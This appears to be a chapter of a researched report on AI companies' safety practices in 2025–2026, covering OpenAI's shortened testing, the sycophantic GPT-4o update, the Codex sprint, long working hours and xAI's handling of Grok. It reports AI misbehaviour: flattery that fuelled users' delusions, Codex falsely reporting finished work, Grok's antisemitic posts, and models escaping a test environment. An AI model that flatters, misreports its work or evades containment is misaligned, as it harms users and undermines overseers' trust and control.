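In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* that it had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article. Staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI hoped to release its reasoning model o3 as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. One person testing o3 called the approach "reckless" because demand for the models was rising along with their potential for misuse.

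OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it still tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson later told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that it was not "very fair" to say the company had reduced its testing.

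The comparison between months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3 somewhat exaggerates the change if it sets the total time for GPT-4 against the shortest access any tester got to o3. A company that releases models more often may also learn about the next model from tests on the last one. Still, giving some testers less than a week is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to allocate more time.

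Two of the complaints in the article were about what OpenAI tested, and faster tests would not resolve them. The first concerned fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised data. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models, for example on virology, to find out how dangerous they could become if misused. People familiar with such tests said they were expensive because they require outside experts, new data, engineers and computing power. OpenAI had done them only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company could be underestimating the worst risks.

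OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run fine-tuning tests and that it was confident in its methods. The following week it published a revised Preparedness Framework. Adler was glad to see an update but criticised the company for quietly dropping its earlier promise to test fine-tuned models.

The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training ends, and then released a later version. The company said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched, which may well be true of most checkpoints. But even a modest change in training can alter how a model behaves, as happened with the GPT-4o update within two weeks.

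The same month, Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of the preparedness team some weeks earlier, after less than a year. OpenAI had reassigned his predecessor in July 2024. The company told Obsolete that it had moved all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the preparedness work across several teams. This could make safety part of more people's jobs, but it could also make the company's promises harder to track. One former employee already had trouble tracking them, writing of their time there, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it."

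### When more testing time helps

A calculation with invented numbers helps to judge OpenAI's defence that automated tests save time. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one conversation out of 10,000, and testers hold 500 conversations a day.

If the fault has a chance *p* of appearing in a single conversation, the chance that it stays hidden through *n* separate conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the testers have seen the fault is about 30% after 7 days and 3,500 conversations, and about 88% after 42 days and 21,000 conversations.

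A team would probably miss this fault in one week but find it in six. The fault would matter in practice because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI put the number at 500 million a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 50,000 times a week.

Automation changes the result because software can hold many more conversations in a day. But an automated test counts only the faults that someone has programmed it to look for. The table compares the two human teams with an automated test that runs ten times as many conversations.

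| Invented test | Conversations | Chance of noticing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| People, 7 days | 3,500 | 30% |
| People, 42 days | 21,000 | 88% |
| Software, 7 days, recognises the fault every time | 35,000 | 97% |
| Software, 7 days, recognises the fault one time in ten | 35,000 | 30% |

OpenAI's defence is therefore sound for faults that its software can recognise reliably. For these, a week of automated testing does better than six weeks of human testing. That advantage disappears if the software misses nine faults out of ten, and if nobody has written a test for a fault, running more conversations does not help.

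The formula also assumes that every test conversation is equally likely to reveal the fault, but testers learn as they go. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, perhaps because testers needed that long to learn how to elicit them. Some faults also take a long time to develop within a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, so even many short tests could miss the problem entirely.

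### How OpenAI tested the April 2025 update

OpenAI gave a detailed account of the second decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch. For each one, staff make many small changes to the training, test them independently and combine them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals determine which answers the model learns to prefer. These signals reflect, for instance, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

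The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

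OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. Staff ran automated evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI could block a launch based on separate safety evaluations, but these focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health, so a model that was too agreeable towards ordinary users could pass them.

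The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model to compare their reactions with those of other users. The test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who got the new model seemed to like the update.

Finally, experienced staff talked to the model at length to see how it behaved, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

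The update had scored well and users liked it, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. The people in charge considered holding it back but released it because of the users' response. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong with its behavior. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

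The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The longer account deserves that praise because OpenAI admitted that it had overridden a warning, which was more embarrassing than saying that nobody had noticed the problem.

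### What employees said about the decision

Seven months later, the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. According to the article, engineers had created many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the user trial, users preferred answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

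The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too quick to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes testers who had a vague feeling but did not connect it with sycophancy, whereas the employees describe a team that had identified the problem and was discussing it. Both could be accurate if the team talked about sycophancy on Slack but wrote only about tone in its formal feedback. In that case, the most useful part of the warning may not have reached the people deciding, much as Google's leaders may not have seen the recommendation against releasing Bard. If the decision-makers did know what the team was discussing, OpenAI understated in its published account how clear the warning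 was. The Slack messages would probably settle this, but they are not public.

The *Times* account also gives more weight to how OpenAI measured success. In early 2023 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began tracking in detail how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at this share because it shows whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are often a sensible sign of usefulness, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them or because they have become dependent on it, and the measure does not distinguish between these reasons.

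OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before the update. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers worked with a team at MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But it was a reason to be suspicious when a new version did well because people came back to it more often.

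### Why more time might not have helped

The calculation above concerned a fault so rare that testers might never see it, but the sycophancy in HH was common enough that testers saw it before the launch and the public saw it almost immediately. If it appeared in one conversation out of ten, which is again an invented number, a tester would have an 88% chance of encountering it within 20 conversations, which could be done in an afternoon.

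A longer user trial could even have made the decision worse. People in the trial did prefer HH, but that preference was the problem, and more users would have made OpenAI more certain of it. Neither OpenAI nor the employees mentioned a deadline that forced the release. Competition may have mattered less directly, by making the company care so much about how often people came back.

The people who approved the launch had some grounds for doing so. Expert testers can dislike a new tone for reasons that most users don't share, and a company that stopped every update someone found slightly off would rarely improve its product. In its account, OpenAI did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, which would help in assessing the decision.

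Besides releasing the model or abandoning it, the decision-makers could have asked the testers to describe what felt wrong and then spent a few days measuring it. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on such tests. Instead, the company treated release as the default and asked whether the testers' impressions were strong enough to prevent it. Decisions framed this way usually favor numbers over impressions, even when the numbers don't measure what the impressions are about.

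The quick withdrawal gives some support to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, since users exposed the fault within a weekend and the company reversed the update. But the policy works best for faults that annoy users enough to make them complain. OpenAI went back to a version known as GG, released in late March, which was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG's flattery was less blatant, so it caused less of an outcry.

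It may have done more damage than HH, because people used it for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

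Some employees had worried about such users much earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the risks of AI companions in memos and on Slack. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Employees could evidently raise the subject, but five years later the company still had no launch test for a chatbot that was too eager to please.

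### The new launch rules

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

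The commitment on testers' impressions addresses the mistake most directly. It is close to the advance agreement on objections that Kroll and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI did not explain how serious an impression must be to count, or who decides when testers and user data disagree, so an executive could still dismiss a particular doubt as too weak.

Outsiders can check the sycophancy tests more easily. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. After the release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

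Some users found the new model cold and missed the old one. In his "code orange" message that October, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. By then, Altman had announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

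## The seven-week Codex sprint and working hours in AI companies

Employees complained about the pace of the Bard and GPT-4o launches, but Calvin French-Owen, then an engineer at OpenAI, counts the launch he worked on among the highlights of his career. In spring 2025 he helped build Codex, an AI agent that writes and corrects software, and worked harder than he had in nearly a decade. He described the experience that July in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a memoir published three weeks after he left the company. Willison, the software developer who had praised OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, wrote that he had not seen such detail about OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else.

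French-Owen had co-founded the data company Segment. He writes that he did not leave OpenAI over a personal conflict and that he might go back one day, which makes him a sympathetic source. He also acknowledges that he saw only a small part of a large company.

### Seven weeks from first code to launch

In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February, staff were using several such tools internally and felt pressure to release one because coding products were multiplying outside the company. French-Owen returned early from paternity leave to help. A week later OpenAI merged two teams, a merger he calls "slightly chaotic", and the sprint began. The team launched the product within seven weeks of writing its first lines of code.

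The Codex team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing staff, and a product manager. It also built on other teams' work. When it needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet the launch date, it asked their managers for help and got two the next day.

Most nights French-Owen was up until 11 or midnight. His newborn woke him at 5:30, and he left for the office at 7. He worked most weekends too. The night before the launch, five people stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy the company's main server software, then returned for the 8 a.m. announcement.

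French-Owen does not describe a manager ordering anyone to work these hours. He writes that the team pushed hard "because every week counted". Gizmodo presented the same memoir as a story about the strain on the people who built the product. Both readings can be right, since people can choose a schedule that exhausts them. French-Owen also thanks his partner for doing most of the childcare. His colleagues may have felt differently, but none of them has published a comparable account.

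Enthusiasm can affect safety deliberation even when nobody is afraid to speak up. Someone who badly wants a product to succeed has less reason to look for grounds for delay, and may overlook concerns that a more detached colleague would raise. French-Owen does not report that this happened with Codex.

### Acting without permission

OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. By the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He writes that such growth breaks almost everything, including communication, reporting lines and the way a company ships products. Rapid growth probably also makes it harder to escalate concerns, because new employees have to learn who can act on a warning while managers' jobs are changing.

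When French-Owen arrived and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although OpenAI later introduced such plans. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four Codex prototypes existed before the company decided to launch one. The team that was going to do the work usually made the technical decisions, rather than a central committee. That December, Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, similarly wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that the company does not follow a typical product roadmap and that researchers can change its direction.

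This freedom could help safety work, because a researcher worried about a risk can start studying it without first persuading a manager. But French-Owen says that if people consider a problem boring or solved, probably nobody will work on it. A lot of safety testing is boring, because someone has to run the same evaluations on every new version of a model and investigate small changes in the scores. A company that relies on people's curiosity may neglect this work unless it assigns it to someone.

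Simo wrote that safety at OpenAI is "everyone's job", unlike at companies where a separate team checks the product just before launch. Engineers who feel responsible for safety are more likely to consider it early, when changes are easier to make. They also have the most to lose from a delay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still reviewed Codex separately.

Almost all communication took place on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and French-Owen received only about ten emails in his time there. Senior executives, including Altman and Brockman, regularly joined the discussions, so an employee could in principle warn them directly. But some employees may find it harder to object in front of the people who set the pace. The memoir contains no example of anyone using Slack to question a launch, so it doesn't show which effect was stronger. Secrecy limited how much colleagues knew about one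 another's work. French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on, and different Slack workspaces had different permissions.

French-Owen's colleagues at OpenAI closely watched Meta, Google and Anthropic. They also paid a lot of attention to Twitter, now called X, and there was a good chance that someone at the company would see a popular post about OpenAI and consider acting on it. A friend joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes", though French-Owen notes that it also relied on usage and growth figures. This kind of attention mainly catches faults that users complain about, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

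### His view of OpenAI's safety work

French-Owen thinks OpenAI takes safety more seriously than people who read its critics might expect. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection (where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads). Fewer worked on what he calls theoretical risks, such as a model seeking power or AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control.

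He is a good source on which risks came up in daily work, but his job left him less able to judge whether the work on them was sufficient. The priorities he describes fit the approach that Altman and Brockman defended after Leike resigned. The risks he calls theoretical became more practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

French-Owen says most of the safety work was never published, and he thinks OpenAI should release more of it. If he is right, outsiders who judge the company by its publications underestimate how much safety work it does, but they cannot verify his account.

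### What OpenAI tested before the Codex launch

OpenAI published a safety report for Codex, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), dated 16 May, the day of the launch. The agent used codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 with extra training in software engineering. OpenAI concentrated on four risks specific to the product: users might ask Codex to write malicious software, attackers might hijack it through prompt injection, it might make coding mistakes, or it might claim to have finished work it had not done.

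Despite the hurry, OpenAI staff found and partly fixed Codex's tendency to make false claims about its work. In early tests, Codex often reported success when given an impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI then trained the model on tasks with missing files and other obstacles, penalising reports that did not match what it had done and rewarding it for admitting that it was stuck. In artificial test cases, the share in which Codex correctly said it could not complete the task rose from 15% to 85%.

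Codex also refused 97% of requests in a large automated test of malware tasks and 98% of those in a smaller set by policy experts. It ignored 98% of attempted prompt injections. Running the agent in a closed-off container on OpenAI's servers, without internet access, was a simpler safeguard and probably mattered more than any of these scores. Even if its training failed, Codex could not attack a website or send a user's code to a stranger's server. French-Owen lists internet access among the features the team built, but at launch the container had it only during setup, before the agent took control.

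This restriction made the product less useful. The review *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing* complained that much of the frustration in coding with AI comes from tasks that involve websites. It still judged OpenAI's precautions reasonable and gave the company credit for publishing a safety report on a preview product initially available only to customers paying $200 a month. The reviewer was less satisfied with the 85% score for honesty about failed tasks and wanted more detail on catastrophic risks.

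To assess those risks, OpenAI relied on its earlier tests of o3. It argued that the extra training had not substantially changed the model's most dangerous abilities, and cited codex-1's similar performance on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that codex-1 did not reach the "High" level in any of the three categories it tracked. It had reached the same conclusion about o3, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

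Reusing results is sensible when two models are nearly identical. But SWE-bench measures how well a model repairs software, which is only indirect evidence of its skill at breaking into computers and almost no evidence of its abilities in biology. OpenAI also used the o3 it announced in December 2024 for the comparison, without saying how closely that model matched the one it released in the spring. Some of the people who tested o3 had less than a week, and anything they missed would also be missing from the results the Codex team reused.

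OpenAI did not disclose how long the Codex tests took, and French-Owen does not mention them in his account of the sprint. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers had enough time or whether anyone asked for more.

### Brin's memo and the 60-hour week

In February 2025, a few weeks before the Codex sprint began, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini that about 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". He wrote that some people worked much more but could burn out or lose creativity. He criticised the few who did the bare minimum, calling them unproductive and demoralising to everyone else. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. Google's official policy still required only three days (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*).

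Brin based the figure on his own experience and cited no data. His only formal role was his seat on the board, but employees find it hard to treat a founder's recommendation as optional, particularly when it comes with criticism of those who work less.

The Verge published the full memo in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. The memo's last point concerned safeguards more directly than working hours. Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and said the company needed to trust its users. The Verge interpreted this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails. His complaint may have been fair, since an assistant that refuses harmless questions is a bad product and no safer. But he did not distinguish unnecessary filters from necessary ones. An employee who wanted to spend another week on a safeguard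 would now have to argue against a founder's stated wishes.

### Reports of longer hours

Top researchers and executives at the largest AI companies regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, according to the October *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, 2025). A 100-hour week means more than 14 hours a day with no day off. The reporters found these schedules among a fairly small group, many of whom improve the main models or turn new abilities into products. Several compared the experience to war. They said the work had exhausted them and kept them from family and friends, but that they did it by choice.

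Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said he and his colleagues were trying to understand the models faster than the models were changing. This kind of urgency comes from concern about safety. If safety researchers do not control how fast the models improve, they fall further behind by working more slowly.

OpenAI gave its staff a week off in summer 2025 while Meta was recruiting its researchers. Futurism, citing *Wired*, reported that OpenAI employees often worked up to 80 hours a week. Olsen and Bobrowsky's sources said that some start-ups' employment contracts specified more than 80 hours.

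The best-known name for these schedules is "996", meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, 996 was common at Chinese technology companies until China banned it from 2021. In August 2025, the newsletter described extreme hours as a new trend at AI start-ups. Fortune reported that American companies adopted intense schedules partly to compete with China. People in China may still work long hours despite the ban, so American staff do not necessarily work longer than their Chinese rivals.

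Accounts from 2026 describe similar hours. The BBC interviewed current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that August, and TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarises its report. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former OpenAI technical employee, who left in 2025, described working at least 70 hours in most weeks, regular "crisis meetings", and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. The reviews may matter more for safety deliberation than the hours, because employees who fear losing their jobs have a reason to avoid delaying a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

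### What anyone has measured

These figures come from what employees told reporters, not from time records, and people differ in what they count as work. Meta staff told the BBC that they felt on call even when they were not actively working. One person might count that time in a 90-hour week and another might not. The reporters also sought out people with intense jobs, so their figures are not averages for any company.

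The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider. In Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays*, the economist Ara Kharazian compared restaurant, delivery and takeaway purchases from January to August 2025 with those from the same months of 2024. He measured each hour's share of the week's purchases so that growth in card use would not distort the result. For businesses based in San Francisco, the share rose markedly between noon and midnight on Saturdays. The increase in New York was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m.

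Ramp's data is decent evidence that more people in San Francisco were working on Saturdays. It does not show how many hours they worked, and some of the increase could come from companies starting to pay for weekend meals. The increase also appeared in other industries, although Ramp's customers tend to be technology-minded. Olsen and Bobrowsky cite the same data, so their article does not independently confirm Ramp's analysis.

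AI tools have not obviously shortened the working week. Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI* describes ongoing research at the University of California, Berkeley, that followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. Employees using AI worked faster, took on more tasks and let work spread into their breaks, often without a manager asking. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that this figure overstates the productivity gain, but the extra code may still add to the work of whoever has to check it.

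Several prominent people have left demanding AI jobs for health reasons. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, said in July 2026 that she could no longer keep up the pace and had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, also mentions Simo, who gave up her full-time role at OpenAI, and Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI who became an informal adviser. Simo has a chronic circulatory condition and Yang has Lyme disease, so their cases are not evidence that long hours made them ill.

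### Fatigue and judgement

Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo family of language models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork makes his approach narrower and less creative, and makes him worse at spotting technical dead ends. If other researchers react similarly, a tired team might keep pursuing a bad plan because nobody notices the problem. This is one person's impression, but experiments on sleep give some reason to take it seriously.

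In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin, Mullington and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to different amounts of sleep in a laboratory. Some could spend eight, six or four hours a night in bed for two weeks, while others stayed awake for three days. The groups limited to six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, until they had deficits as large as those caused by up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of the decline. French-Owen's schedule during the sprint left him at most about six and a half hours in bed, partly because he had a newborn.

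Hospital trials come closer to real decisions. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild, Cronin and colleagues, 2004) compared junior doctors on two schedules. The traditional schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other removed those shifts and reduced weekly hours. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors, which depend most on judgement, were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule.

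But a later trial in six children's intensive care units had the opposite result. Landrigan, Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, found 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days without the long shifts and 79 with them. Doctors on the shorter schedule each had more patients, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. An AI company that cut its testers' hours without moving the launch date or hiring more people could create the same problem.

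These results apply best to work that demands constant attention. Olsen and Bobrowsky report that some AI companies appoint "captains" for short rotations to monitor a model's outputs closely, and a tired captain could easily miss a warning sign. The five people deploying software at 4 a.m. before the Codex launch were in a similar position. Deciding whether to release a model is different, because several people can discuss it over days and check one another's reasoning. The published accounts of extreme hours also come mostly from people who build models and products, and contain little about how long safety reviewers work.

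## Elon Musk's management of xAI and the safety of Grok, 2025 to 2026

As xAI's owner, Elon Musk could order longer hours and fewer filters himself, while Sergey Brin could only press for them at Google because other people ran the company. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with the leading AI developers. Its main product is the chatbot Grok, which has its own app and also replies to posts on X, the social network Musk owns. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026.

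### How xAI worked

Devin Kim, an engineer who is suing xAI and SpaceX for wrongful dismissal, has given the most detailed account by a named insider. His lawyers filed the complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), in June. It gives only his side of the dispute, which he wants a jury to decide.

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees and was trying to catch up with its competitors. He reported directly to Musk and lived in the office for his first four months. He built xAI's platform for collecting training data, which thousands of people eventually worked on. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead a team under Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led its research and safety efforts, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. Kim could still brief Musk in person.

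Musk spent much more time at xAI after he left his US government role in May 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two sources said Musk was constantly at the office and sometimes slept there. The company advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends.

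People at other AI companies worked similar hours, but Musk's personal attention to what Grok said was more unusual. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is in a custody battle with him over their child, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unafraid to offend. Her dispute with Musk is a reason to treat her account with caution, but he has also intervened in public. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WBUR (2025). A deadline of one night leaves little time to check what else a change to Grok's instructions affects.

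Having few managers between engineers and the owner can also help safety. An engineer who can talk to the owner can raise a warning directly, whereas Google's Bard reviewers depended on a manager to pass theirs on. But engineers also hear the owner's wishes directly, with no one in between whose job is to ask about side effects.

### The changes to Grok's instructions before July 2025

xAI made many of these adjustments in Grok's system prompt, which it could edit quickly and cheaply. Twice in early 2025 it attributed a bad edit to an employee acting alone. In February, someone had told Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder and the chief engineer, blamed a recruit from OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In May, an employee added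 a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public. xAI then promised checks to stop anyone changing the prompts without review. Senators later asked what those checks were, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper.

Other edits were company policy. The New York Times tested their effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the slant came largely from the prompts. At least one edit followed a complaint from Musk, who in June accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about right-wing violence and promised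 to fix it.

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

Late on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's account on X. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and posted suggestions for breaking into a user's home and sexually assaulting him. The company then temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

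Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please its users. xAI said the update had accidentally reactivated old instructions. After testing them, the company identified three as responsible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The instructions were not to worry about offending politically correct people, to keep replies engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The third led Grok to match extremist users. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the underlying model was unaffected.

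Musk had been less confident about the model. Few chief executives of companies xAI's size edit prompts themselves, but he posted on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political tone through the system prompt. In the same post, he said "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

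Even if Lim was right about the cause, the fault appeared within hours, so testing the updated bot on a few hostile threads would probably have revealed it. She told the lawmakers that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Either those evaluations did not cover this kind of code change or they missed an obvious problem. xAI said it had added more pre-release tests. On 15 July it also restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. That was defensible if the old code had caused the trouble, but it shows that the company still wanted the provocative tone.

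Kim argues that the posts proved him right. He had been studying Grok's political and racial bias since June with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and alleges that he warned Ba about it. But the warning he describes was that Grok treated racial groups differently, which is a different fault from copying the tone of extremists. He does not claim to have seen the three instructions before the update. The episode may therefore have been a failure of review in which nobody had identified the problem beforehand.

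### Grok 4 without a system card

Musk announced Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts, and xAI released it without a system card. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had promised transparency about its models' capabilities and risk assessments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek usually published such information, according to Futurism. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Both men work for competitors, and OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing the reports on them. But they eventually published those reports, and anyone could check that xAI had published nothing.

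Hendrycks answered that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details. Kim's allegations suggest that the argument inside the company may have been about guardrails and the strength of the tests. He says Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4, against his and others' advice. That month Kim also proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks can both be right if xAI ran some tests and Kim considered them too weak. A system card would have let outsiders judge whether the tests were adequate.

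It might also have prepared users for Grok 4 sometimes searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the details.

xAI later became more open. When Norman Mu, who led its safety team, left, he listed the company's first risk management framework and first model cards among the team's achievements. Stelling and colleagues scored that framework's actual safeguards very low.

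### Kim's warnings and dismissal

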